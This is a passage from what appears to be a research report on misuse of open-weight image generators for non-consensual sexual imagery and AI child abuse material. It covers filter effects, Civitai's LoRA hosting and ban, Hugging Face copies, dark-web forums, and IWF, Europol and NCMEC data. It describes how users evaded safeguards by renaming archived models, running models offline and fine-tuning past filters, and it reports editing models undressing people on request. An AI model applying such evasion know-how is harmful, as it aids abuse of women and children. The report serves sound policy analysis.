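The factor of 2.4 is probably not a fair estimate of the filter's effect, because the filter itself seems to have put people off version 2. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The classifier had discarded many harmless pictures of people along with the sexual ones, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, clothed or not.

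Some users also left because the filter worked as Stability AI intended and version 2 could not generate NSFW content. One Reddit post that Kamachee and colleagues quote said people had "abandoned" version 2 for this reason. Their departure probably also reduced the number of ordinary models, since people who make sexual models may make ordinary ones too, and would make both for the generator they prefer.

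Version 2 also replaced OpenAI's text encoder, the component that turns a written prompt into numbers the image model can follow, with a new one called OpenCLIP. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* credits OpenCLIP with much better image quality, but it recognized far fewer names. Mostaque said that OpenAI's data had contained "loads of celebrities and artists" and that LAION's did not. Prompts that had worked in version 1 stopped working, which annoyed users who imitated particular artists. Fortune (2022) listed the loss of both celebrities and NSFW content as reasons for the controversy.

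The encoder may also account for some of the extra fall in sexual use, the factor of 2.4. A generator that doesn't recognise an actress's name is less useful for making sexual fakes of her, however many nudes were in its training data. For fakes of celebrities, the encoder could have mattered more than the filter, although users could fine-tune the model on pictures of a celebrity's face.

Version 1 also had a three-month head start. By November, people had built models and tools for it, and their LoRAs generally would not work with version 2, so even a better generator would have had trouble persuading them to switch.

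Only weeks after version 2.0, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had fine-tuned from 2.0 on data with a much looser filter. The model card lists the new cutoff as 0.98, so the filter removed only images that the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe. The company said that pictures of people improved and many old prompts worked again. Kamachee and colleagues included version 2.1 in their counts, and the total for ordinary models was still only about 930. This suggests that the strict first filter was not the only thing keeping people away. But version 2.1 started from the filtered model and still had restricted data, and version 2 may already have had a bad reputation by then.

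The filter's effect on the number of NSFW models was at most about 2.4-fold if it had nothing to do with version 2's general unpopularity, and the full 199-fold if it caused all of that unpopularity. The effect was probably somewhere in between, given Stability AI's own account of the damage to pictures of people, but the Civitai counts can't narrow the range further.

A developer could easily adopt a filter that removed sexual images but left the model good at drawing people, whereas one that worked mainly by making the model bad at drawing people would drive away ordinary users too. OpenAI's experience with DALL-E 2 suggests that filtering need not do so much damage, since the filters removed only about 5 percent of the training data and the company was able to correct much of the bias they introduced.

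### Version 1 was still there

Anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, and most people who wanted sexual images presumably did. The gap between 37,075 models and 186 therefore shows which generator they chose, but the total number of sexual images they made may not have fallen.

The gap is also weak evidence of how hard it is to undo a data filter, because few people had any reason to spend time and money retraining version 2 while version 1 already did what they wanted. Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune version 2 on sexual images, and the 186 NSFW models show that some people did. The filtered versions may have had some ability to produce explicit images even before fine-tuning. A Forbes article in the AI Incident Database reports Thiel's view that versions of Stable Diffusion other than 1.5 could also produce some.

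If there had been no unfiltered version 1, many more of them might have tried. Around the time of version 2's release, one online community was already planning a crowdfunding campaign for unrestricted image models.

Filtering would have been most likely to work in August 2022, before any version of Stable Diffusion was public. If Stability AI had filtered version 1, the first users would have had to collect sexual images and train the model on them before they could generate much sexual imagery. OpenAI's GLIDE experiment supports this, since the filtered copy was less explicit from the start. It is much less certain how long the obstacle would have lasted, because that depended on how soon hobbyists could fine-tune around it or another developer released an unfiltered model.

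## Civitai and Hugging Face: shared models of real people

By the end of 2024, Civitai, the most active hub for image models, hosted more than 34,000 downloadable models of specific people. Nearly all of the people in the samples researchers checked were women. Civitai banned such models in May 2025, but users copied thousands of them elsewhere, and members of one message board were still sharing links to working copies in early 2026.

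A model of a real person is usually a LoRA. Someone collects pictures of the person, in some cases as few as 20, trains the LoRA in perhaps a quarter of an hour and uploads the small file to a hub, which gives it a page with a title, tags and example images. Anyone can then download the file and run it with a compatible checkpoint, without collecting pictures or knowing how training works, whereas makers on MrDeepFakes needed thousands of pictures for each new target. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) calls these models "powerful multipliers" because one person does the work for everybody else.

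People who couldn't train a LoRA could pay someone else to do it through Civitai's "bounties", in which users described what they wanted and offered a reward in the site's virtual currency. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Most were for a LoRA, and about half as many were for finished images. Real people were the subject of 323 bounties, of which 289 were for women and only 24 were openly sexual. Rewards averaged between $5 and $6 across all bounties, while a custom video on MrDeepFakes cost $87.50 on average. A buyer could also reuse a LoRA any number of times.

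Hubs are more useful than forums of finished images for tracing harm, because a LoRA's page normally lists the base model it needs. But hubs don't record what users do with a LoRA after downloading it.

### Counting the models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute made the best-known count of models of real people. Civitai allowed uploaders to tag their models, and an early check showed that models tagged "Celebrity" almost always imitated a real person, so the researchers collected every model with that tag. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since Civitai launched in November 2022. Four-fifths of the models were LoRAs.

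The tag covered more people than its name suggests. More than a thousand of the models also had tags for Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Together, only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the whole collection. Half of the accounts had uploaded just one model, while one had uploaded 975.

The study's figure of 96 percent women comes from a different and much smaller sample. For this sample, Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in their names. (Flux is an open-weight image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.) They excluded models with few downloads and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. Of these, 2,083 imitated real people, 2,008 of whom appeared to be women.

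Later writers often apply the 96 percent figure to the full collection, as Ghosh and colleagues do, and they are probably not far wrong. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted a woman. In the full collection, 6,883 models were tagged "female" and 99 "male", but most had neither tag.

The hand-labelled sample also shows how quickly people adopted a new base model. On Civitai, 35 percent of the Flux LoRAs in the sample imitated real people, compared with 11 percent of the Stable Diffusion LoRAs, although Flux had been out for only about four months. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in the month Flux was released and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024. Hawkins and colleagues chose both model families in advance, and both are open-weight, so the sample can't show how often people used other models.

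Wagner and Cetinic counted the models differently and got almost the same total. They collected data on 231,252 models and 40,630,560 images that users had posted on Civitai up to the end of 2024. They used a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's own records instead of the uploaders' tags. The flag marked 33,804 LoRAs and similar add-ons, 15 percent of all such files. The close match suggests that both figures are sound for openly labelled models, though both methods would miss a model whose uploader had hidden its purpose.

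Software then extracted names from the models' titles and found 16,078 different people, an average of at most about two models per person. Actors were the largest group, and porn performers were the second largest among women.

Despite their number, the 40 million images are limited evidence about sexual fakes. Wagner and Cetinic report that the NSFW share rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024, but they counted as NSFW every image rated above Civitai's mildest level, including pictures with revealing clothes or violence. Civitai's rules also banned sexual images of real people, so users who made them had good reason to post them elsewhere.

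In a small experiment in the same study, Wagner and Cetinic prompted each of the ten most downloaded checkpoints for a picture of a woman, with no further description. Most of the results were nude, while the same request for a man often produced someone in work clothes. With a checkpoint like that, a LoRA trained only on red-carpet photographs of an actress could easily produce nude pictures of her.

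Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive" context, but Hawkins and colleagues explain that in practice the ban applied only to what appeared on the site. A model of a real person could stay up as long as the example images on its page were not sexual.

### What a download proves

A download count shows how many times people or programs fetched a file. It doesn't show that anyone made an image with the file, that the image was sexual or that anybody else saw it. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that hub data cannot produce statistics on how much NCII people generate.

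Some downloads led to no images. People archiving Civitai's models had to download them in bulk, and Wagner and Cetinic took training data from the files of popular models. Other downloads led to harmless pictures, such as fan portraits or satire. Only 14.5 percent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and 0.2 percent were tagged "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders avoided explicit tags because of the site's rules. That is likely, given that 14 of the 100 most downloaded models were of porn performers, but nobody knows how many uploaders did so.

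The count also misses a lot of use, because a company needs only one copy of a model to serve any number of users. Civitai's users could spend credits to generate images on its servers without downloading anything. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a survey of models whose makers advertise them for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict, found two other companies that ran 3,930 of these models for paying or visiting software developers through APIs.

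Many LoRAs are never published. People trained 446,000 LoRAs on Civitai in 2024, according to the site's own figures, which Kamachee and colleagues cite. Wagner and Cetinic found only 221,304 public add-ons of all kinds, accumulated over more than two years. So probably at least half of the LoRAs trained in 2024 stayed private, although many of these may have been failed attempts.

Download totals from the two hubs can't be added together because Civitai publishes lifetime downloads, while Hugging Face publishes downloads for the past month. In the hand-labelled sample, models of real people had about 1.5 million lifetime downloads on Civitai and 78,000 downloads in one month on Hugging Face.

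The most serious problem is that public hubs will always appear to be full of celebrities, even if most victims are private individuals. Strangers have a use for a LoRA of a famous actress but hardly any for one of somebody's colleague. A man who trains a LoRA of his colleague therefore has little reason to publish it, and may want to keep it secret.

Evidence from a message board where people request and post finished fakes supports this. Cui and colleagues studied the board in early 2026 and found that 55.8 percent of the sexual fakes showed people who were not celebrities. Yet the sexual models that members shared there overwhelmingly depicted female celebrities. The software that sorted the fakes classified 88 of 100 test images correctly, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the contrast with the hubs is large.

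Download counts are poor evidence about victims who are not public figures, because fake images of them may come from an unpublished LoRA or from an editing tool that needs only one photograph.

### Civitai's ban in May 2025

Civitai had already tried a narrower ban in August 2024, when it prohibited bounties for pictures or models of real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such bounties continued, and some were still on the site when they wrote their study. Of the 24 openly sexual bounties for real people, 10 lacked the notice Civitai was supposed to display reminding users that only decent images of real people were allowed.

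Civitai did more when its income was at risk. Its card processor cut it off in May 2025, and users could no longer buy credits by card from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing every model and image of a real person, famous or not, including non-sexual ones. It described this as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new laws. President Trump had just signed the Take It Down Act, and the EU had passed its AI Act the year before.

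The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed the decision and predicted that all of the roughly 35,000 models in the study would disappear from the site. Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. The higher figure is plausible given the earlier counts, since users had been adding more than 2,000 a month.

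But Civitai had hinted earlier in May that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules, which gave users who wanted to archive the models time to start organising on the chat service Discord. Some shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies meaningless names so that searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them. A separate website matched each deleted model to its new location.

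In July 2025 a 404 Media reporter used that website and the list of deleted models to find more than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted. The true share may have been higher, because the reporter may have missed some copies and users could have put others elsewhere.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later, its head of communications told the news site Transformer that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", and asked for reports of specific models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that the company had not acted on the first article. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the copies stayed up for nearly five months.

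It was unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. The 404 Media reporter found a ban on sexual content made without consent, but no explicit ban on models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues read the same policy more strictly, pointing to a clause against content published without the consent of the people it represents. Such models would probably all violate that clause.

Hugging Face could have found many of the copies without relying on reports. The archivists' website let users look up a model by its file fingerprint, a short code that is the same for every exact copy. A host with a list of the deleted models' fingerprints could automatically check new uploads against it. Uploaders could avoid this by slightly altering the files, but they would have to alter thousands of models, and their website would need a new way to match them.

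The best evidence on access after the ban comes from early 2026. Members of the message board that Cui and colleagues studied shared links to 1,451 sexual models, including 864 LoRAs of particular people. Most of these links led to an archive, and almost all the models in it had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. Sixty-three percent had disappeared from their original hub at least once but could still be downloaded, so deletion often failed to prevent access. This doesn't show how often deletion succeeded, because members had no reason to share links to models that could no longer be downloaded.

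Wang and colleagues looked at eight hubs and archives up to May 2026 and identified 23,947 models that their makers advertised for prohibited or restricted uses, from sexual images to copyright infringement. About 12 percent were available through an archive although the original hub had banned them. This archive has no content rules, but it mainly lists models and links to files on other hosts. Companies with content rules run some of those hosts, and if they deleted the files, the links would stop working.

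Only 935 of the models openly offered the likeness of a real person. This doesn't show that nearly all of the 34,000 on Civitai before the ban had gone, because the two counts used different methods. Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords, while Hawkins and colleagues could collect everything under a single tag. A keyword search would also miss copies with meaningless names. The low number shows that open labelling has become rare, but perhaps little more.

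Sharing may have moved to forums. Medeiros and colleagues recorded a brief rise in posts about models and similar resources on one discussion site in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's ban may have caused it. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they had no pre-ban level for comparison.

The ban probably deterred casual users much more than determined ones. Before it, any visitor to Civitai could browse models of celebrities by tag and generate pictures of them on the site. Afterwards, a newcomer had to learn that an archive existed, find the model there and run it somewhere else. The ban made much less difference to people who already knew the forums. 404 Media predicted at the time that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual porn "at least temporarily". This evidence is consistent with that prediction, which is hard to test because nobody has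 published a count of sexual fakes made with these models before and after the ban. Even a clear fall would be hard to attribute to the ban, since MrDeepFakes closed and the Take It Down Act became law in the same month.

### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

A ban on models of particular people doesn't cover general editing models, which can digitally undress anyone from a single photograph. AI Forensics investigated such editing models available through Hugging Face's Spaces in June and July 2026.

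It tested nine leading models, and seven undressed the person pictured after one short request, with no attempt to trick them. It also reviewed the code of nearly 500 popular Hugging Face Spaces. Few checked finished images, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

The best evidence of what people wanted is the requests they sent to AI Forensics' dummy Spaces, which returned only error messages. Press coverage and the project's web page are unclear about what some of the resulting percentages refer to, but the full report is clear. The request counts below are calculated from the report's percentages.

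| Requests to the AI Forensics Spaces in one week | Percentage | Percentage of what | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73 | All 1,081 requests | about 789 |
| Sought to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83 | Sexual requests | about 655 |
| Targeted a minor | 6.7 | Sexual requests | about 53 |
| Involved a recognisable person | 3.6 | All requests | about 39 |

About 61 percent of all requests were to undress or sexualise someone, and about 5 percent targeted a minor. Women made up 95 percent of the people users tried to undress or sexualise.

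The number of people who made these requests is unknown because AI Forensics, to protect privacy, recorded nothing that would identify a user. It removed duplicates, but someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again several times. If people retried sexual requests more often than requests to remove a background, 73 percent would overstate the share of users who made sexual requests. AI Forensics argues that the figure is a lower bound for such tools because it had not advertised its Spaces as sexual. That makes sense for Spaces that are advertised as sexual, but one week of data from a few new pages can't establish a minimum for every image editor on the site.

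An AI model classified the requests, and the investigators checked only some of its decisions by hand. They also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Some were probably AI-generated, and a fake nude of a person who doesn't exist is not NCII. Even so, most of the pictures showed people who were not recognisable, whereas nearly all the models shared on Civitai depicted someone with a public following.

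Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, repeated both statements from WIRED's report in her letter of 30 July. She asked whether the company had ever tried either measure and what had prevented it, and requested answers by 20 August.

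The company's technical objection has some merit, because each Space runs its own developer's code and a filter that suits one may not work with another. But Hugging Face can find tools that undress people without reading every prompt. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests whether an app can produce NCII. AI Forensics ran it on Spaces and automatically identified some that could.

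If most leading editing models comply with a plain request, as seven of the nine did, regular testing of this kind would flag many popular general-purpose tools along with those built for undressing. Removing them all would deprive ordinary users of many useful tools. Hugging Face could instead require developers to add a check on finished images before it lists their Spaces. Stable Diffusion's old safety filter, which the few moderated Spaces typically use, already checks images this way. Visitors to a Space can't switch the check off, unlike people running a private copy.

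The EU's new ban also seems easier to apply to hosted tools than to downloadable models, because a visitor who uploads a photograph to a Space and types a short request has made no "significant technical modification".

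## Dark-web forums: the tools behind AI-generated child abuse material

In a technical note to EU governments, Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, said that people who make AI CSAM often start in public developer communities such as Civitai and Hugging Face and later discuss their models on the dark web. The dark web is a part of the internet that search engines do not index and that people need special software to reach.

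Dark-web forums provide the strongest evidence linking any one type of harm to open-weight models. Members recommend these models to each other and share add-on files that work only with them. But some of these forums ban online generators, so their posts are limited evidence of which tools offenders elsewhere use.

The timing is also consistent with the use of open-source models. Ó Ciardha and colleagues call the arrival of open-source diffusion models in 2021 and 2022 a "significant step-change" in misuse after the earlier face-swapping tools. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) first saw AI-generated abuse images in spring 2023, less than a year after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.

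### One forum, counted twice

The IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) contains the first detailed count. Analysts identified all 20,254 AI-generated images that members of one dark-web forum posted in September 2023. They set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly not criminal. Twelve analysts then spent a combined 87.5 hours on the other 11,108 and judged 2,978 of them criminal under UK law, about 15 percent of all the AI images posted. Just over half of the images they rejected at this stage showed children without any sexual activity.

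For *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024), the IWF returned to the same forum in March and April 2024. Analysts found 3,512 criminal images, 18 percent more than in the first study. Yet members seem to have posted far fewer AI images overall, since MSPoweruser's *UK anti-child porn organization reports surge in porn AI deepfakes* (2024) gives a total of just over 12,000. The share of realistic criminal images in the most severe legal category rose from 22 to 32 percent. Analysts also found nine deepfake videos, up from none.

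These changes may be weak evidence about offenders in general. The IWF warned in 2023 that a few regular contributors had posted large batches of the images, so the totals could change a lot if one of them left or a new one joined. The forum's images were also skewed towards less severe material and towards girls. AI material was only a small part of what people shared on dark-web forums at the time.

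In its 2023 study, the IWF found an "overwhelming consensus" among forum members in favour of one open-source program, whose name it withheld from the public version. The program was almost certainly Stable Diffusion, which the IWF described elsewhere in the study as the leading open-source image model and which Europol later named.

One member also explained that Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on much more heavily filtered data, which made nude images of any kind much harder to produce. This is a single comment, but it comes from someone the filter was meant to stop, and it suggests that at least some offenders noticed the filter, although they could keep using version 1.

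### What the yearly totals measure

The IWF also publishes totals for all the AI-generated material its analysts assess as criminal, wherever they find it. The table counts only realistic material, not cartoons or drawings. The 2024 figures come from subtracting the 2025 total from the two-year total of 15,036 in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
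|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included |

In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the IWF announced a 2025 total of 8,029 images and videos, a 14 percent increase. The increase came entirely from video, and the number of still images fell by about a third. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025. That figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which summarises a story in The Guardian. The 40 percent rise is therefore measured against a year when still images had fallen. The 6,310 images are fewer than the IWF found in all of 2024, but 2026 will end far above 2024 if the second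 half of the year is similar.

Offenders probably did not make a third fewer images in 2025 and then suddenly make many more. The IWF says its totals depend partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. In 2023 it acknowledged that it could raise its AI figures by searching where such material was likely to be, but said this would take analysts away from places where they knew they would find photographs of real abuse.

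The 2024 forum study, a proactive search covering one month on a single forum, found 3,512 criminal images, equal to half of that year's total. If the IWF included them in that total, their absence the following year would explain the fall in still images.

Reports from the public differ again, because most people come across this material on ordinary websites. The IWF handled 375 reports containing AI-generated content between April 2023 and March 2024. Nearly all of them concerned the open web, and only 70 contained criminal material. The IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* lists 74 sites for the following six months. A site or a report can contain one image or hundreds, so these counts don't rise and fall together either. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports with realistic AI abuse imagery rose about two and a half times, from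 193 to 491, while the number of images and videos rose by only 14 percent.

The IWF also can't see most of what people share through encrypted chats and peer-to-peer networks, or material that never leaves an offender's computer. The real volume is therefore higher than its totals.

None of these totals is broken down by the model that made the images. The IWF suggests that new open-weight video models may have contributed to the rise in video, but it bases this on its analysts' observations, not on recorded data. The yearly counts are good evidence that AI CSAM exists in quantity and that much of it is now video. Evidence about which models made it has to come from what offenders write and the files they share.

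### Europol's ranking of base models

Europol's note is dated 30 March 2026, and the Council of the EU released a partly redacted version the following month. Europol lists Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Flux as the most popular base models among dark-web offenders who have their own models for making AI CSAM. Alibaba's video model, Wan, was gaining popularity. All four are open-weight. Europol gives no percentages.

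Europol reports that forum members still recommend Stable Diffusion 1.5 to beginners and to people with less powerful computers, although it dates from 2022 and its successors make better pictures. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face a year and a half before the note, evidently without much effect on people who already had a copy or knew where to find one.

The ranking covers only offenders who have their own models, so it excludes anyone who uses an online service. Even if half of all offenders used closed services, the ranking would look the same. It is useful for comparing open-weight models with each other, but not for estimating what share of AI CSAM they produced.

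Some of Europol's agreement with the IWF is repetition, because Europol's sources include the IWF studies of 2023 and 2024. But the ranking must rest partly on newer work, since Flux came out after both studies. Europol also drew on research by a group of police, charities and technology specialists within Interpol's unit for crimes against children.

According to Europol, offenders usually use fine-tuned models and LoRAs that other people have made to produce abusive images, rather than a base model as its developer released it. Most lack the hardware to retrain a whole recent model, so they rely heavily on LoRAs, which are small add-on files. The abusive content in an image "from Flux" may therefore come mainly from changes someone made after Flux was released. The separation between the original model and later changes is less clear for Stable Diffusion 1.5, since the original already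 had some ability to produce such images.

According to the note, one board devoted entirely to AI CSAM had more than 165,000 registered accounts on 6 March 2026. Europol cautions that this isn't the number of unique users, since one person can register more than once. The number of people making images is likely to be a small fraction of that figure, because most members of such communities probably only look. On MrDeepFakes, for example, only a tiny share of registered members had ever uploaded a video, though the two sites are too different to apply the same proportion.

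Technically skilled forum members teach others, and Europol cites guides and beginner-friendly software as evidence that people without much technical knowledge can now make this material.

### Why offenders run models on their own computers

The most commonly cited reason is fear of being caught. Europol found that most of the safety advice offenders gave each other was to run models only on their own machines. IWF analysts saw members warn against cloud services, including xAI's Grok Imagine, because xAI might keep records that would identify them.

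Rebecca Portnoff, who works at the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that there is "almost no way to have oversight" of a model someone has downloaded. She said this gives offenders "a perceived sense of safety". Tangermann (2026), in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*, quotes both remarks from Bloomberg's feature on open-source models and child abuse material. Offenders are less safe than they may feel, because running a model offline hides only the making of an image. Police can still find the files on the computer, and anyone who shares them takes a further risk.

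Offenders also want to avoid refusals. In 2023 the IWF quoted forum members who had tried ordinary online generators and complained that word filters blocked them. It judged that two closed generators, OpenAI's DALL-E and Midjourney, were highly effective at preventing this kind of use. The IWF expected frustrated users to move on quickly to other methods, and some clearly did, because they discussed it on the forum. But anyone who gave up after a refusal had no reason to join, so we can't tell from these complaints how many people the filters stopped.

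The third attraction is that offenders can change the model. Users of a closed service may be able to edit a photograph, but they generally can't retrain the model on pictures they choose and share the result. With open weights, offenders can train a LoRA on images of a particular child, including a child whose abuse is already documented online, and others can use it indefinitely. The IWF has found such files for known victims. New images of these victims can keep appearing long after the original abuse has ended.

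Members of these forums seem to care more about control than image quality. They still prefer open models, although the Internet Watch Foundation's 2026 report cites an estimate that these trail commercial cloud systems by several months. In 2023, some members said they wished for a closed model that was uncensored or could run without the company's server. They would probably use a closed model if its weights leaked. They want a private copy, and open-weight models are currently the easiest way to get one.

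### How many custom models there are

In December 2025 the IWF found 202 individual models available on one dark-web forum. These are better evidence of which tools people use than members' comments, which may be false, because nobody can run a downloaded LoRA without access to the weights of its base model. The collection shows that at least some people had put considerable work into adapting open-weight models for abuse.

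It is harder to tell whether such collections are growing. In 2023 the IWF found just over 100 posts on one forum claiming to share models fine-tuned on abuse material. The number of models may differ from the number of posts, since one post could offer several models and several posts could offer the same one. The two counts may also come from different forums. Europol refers to more than a hundred LoRAs and models that dark-web users had mentioned, but gives no exact total.

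These numbers mostly depend on what uploaders say a model does. The IWF had no authority to test the models it found in 2023. In the United States, attempting to generate child abuse material is illegal, even for a researcher testing whether a model can produce it.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a way to check a LoRA without making an image. They fed random noise into a base model with the LoRA attached and recorded how its internal layers responded. They then trained a classifier on those responses to distinguish abuse models from ordinary ones and from models for legal adult content.

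Authorised organisations gave the researchers access to 126 LoRAs specialised for child abuse material: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and 74 for Flux. The classifier recognised all 126. It also flagged up to about 4 percent of the other LoRAs, which the researchers had collected from Civitai. Some of the flagged adult models may be abuse models that nobody had noticed, but the researchers could not tell these from false positives.

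These numbers do not establish that Flux had overtaken the older models among offenders. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose the three base models in advance and deliberately withheld how they gained access to the LoRAs, so the collection could reflect which files investigators happened to have. It also could not have included a closed model, because the method requires the weights.

Portnoff, a co-author of that study, gave the largest figure. She told Bloomberg that offenders were using more than 500 open-source models to make AI CSAM, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. Tangermann does not specify whether Portnoff was counting base models, checkpoints or LoRAs.

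Most of the 500 models are probably modified versions of a few base models. They are very unlikely to all be base models, since Europol lists only four as popular. Thorn had evidence of modified models on this scale, as its *2025 impact report* records that companies in its safety programme reported removing hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery. However, offenders may no longer be using the removed models, and nothing shows that Portnoff's figure came from those removals.

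If the 500 are modified versions, the earlier figure of fewer than a dozen is hard to explain, because the IWF had already seen more than 100 posts claiming to share such models on a single forum in 2023, a year before Portnoff's starting point. Her earlier count may have used a narrower definition, or experts may have identified only a few of the models that existed. The increase probably combines real growth with better detection. The figure of 500 is plausible as a rough count of known models, but the implied fortyfold rise is much less reliable.

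### What a ban on online generators hides

The board with 165,000 accounts bans members from requesting online image or video generators, and the IWF reports similar bans. Such rules remove some of the evidence researchers need to measure how common these services are. Members who use these services have a reason not to mention it, and people who rely on them entirely may never join.

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose 1,000 people make AI CSAM, half with models on their own computers and half with online services. Suppose also that 200 people from the first group join a forum, but only 10 from the second. Even a researcher who learned which tools every member used would find that about 95 percent ran models on their own computers, although the share among all offenders was 50 percent.

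The forum evidence still has some value despite the ban on asking about online services. Members have good reasons to avoid company servers whatever the rules are, and the hundreds of custom models confirm that many do. It is safe to conclude that open-weight models dominate among the organised, technically active offenders on these forums. The ban also suggests that some people had been asking about online services, since moderators would otherwise have had little need for it.

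People outside the forums appear to use a different mix of tools. In 2024 the IWF noted that websites that generate pornography and websites that "nudify" photographs featured heavily in reports from the public. Either kind may run open-weight models. In 2025 its analysts also found companion chatbot sites where users could generate criminal images during a conversation. Members of the public had reached some of these sites through adverts on mainstream social media, without using the dark web.

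According to InternetUA, Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, had received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed someone had faked or altered a picture of them. It received 397 in all of 2025. The reports don't show which tools were used, and a classmate with a phone app could have made many of these pictures without visiting an abuse forum.

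## Company reports to NCMEC and criminal cases

Members of dark-web forums avoid company servers partly because companies report their users. American companies send these reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and the reports are the largest body of evidence on people who used a company's service anyway. The number of AI-related reports rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, but 1.1 million of the 2025 reports had nothing to do with AI-generated images, and most of the others don't establish that anyone made one.

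### How the CyberTipline works

NCMEC opened the CyberTipline in 1998. Federal law requires American companies to report suspected child abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking once they become aware of it on their services, but doesn't require them to look for it. NCMEC offers them a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, but only 78 companies had chosen to use it by the end of 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies were registered to report, and just over 300 did so that year. Five of them filed more than three-quarters of the 21.3 million reports.

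Generating an image with a model on a private computer does not trigger a report to NCMEC. If the user later posts the image or stores it online, the social network or storage company may report it, and NCMEC will count the report under that company's name. Federal prosecutors allege that one man made 13,000 images with Stable Diffusion and tried to share some with a minor on Instagram. Instagram reported him, according to The New York Times' *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025).

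Reports from AI companies don't always involve closed models. Invoke AI, whose main product was an interface for Stable Diffusion and other open-weight models, filed 2,838 reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). CyberTipline data can show where a company detected material but don't classify images by the kind of model that made them.

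### What the 1.5 million reports contained

NCMEC published its first breakdown of the 2025 reports on 31 March in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Its web page *Generative AI (GAI)* later gave revised values for two of the figures. All the numbers are rounded, and most are minimums.

| AI-related reports in 2025 | First breakdown | Revised page |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million | left out |
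| Abuse material in other training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Attempts using an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Use of AI with an existing abuse file, no text prompt included | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Unclear how AI was involved | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| Total given by NCMEC | 1.5 million | 400,000 |

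In the first breakdown, subtracting Amazon's reports from the total leaves about 400,000, but the other categories add up to only 330,000, and rounding can't easily explain a gap of 70,000. On the revised page, the "unclear" category is larger by roughly that amount, and the categories add up to 397,000. NCMEC gives no reason for the change, but it had probably left some reports unsorted at first. About half of the non-Amazon reports therefore contain too little information to tell what anyone did with AI.

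NCMEC's annual report combines three of the categories and says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. Four-fifths of these are the 145,000 reports on existing abuse files, which are the hardest to interpret. One NCMEC page says these users altered or manipulated the files, while another says they used AI "to engage or alter" them. Engaging with a file could mean uploading it to a chatbot and asking for a description, which produces no new image. It is also unclear whether these users typed no prompt or the companies left the prompts out of their reports.

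Only the smallest of the three, with 7,000 reports, clearly covers finished AI images. Even in those reports, a user who had an image on one company's service may have made it with another company's model or at home.

### Amazon's false alarms

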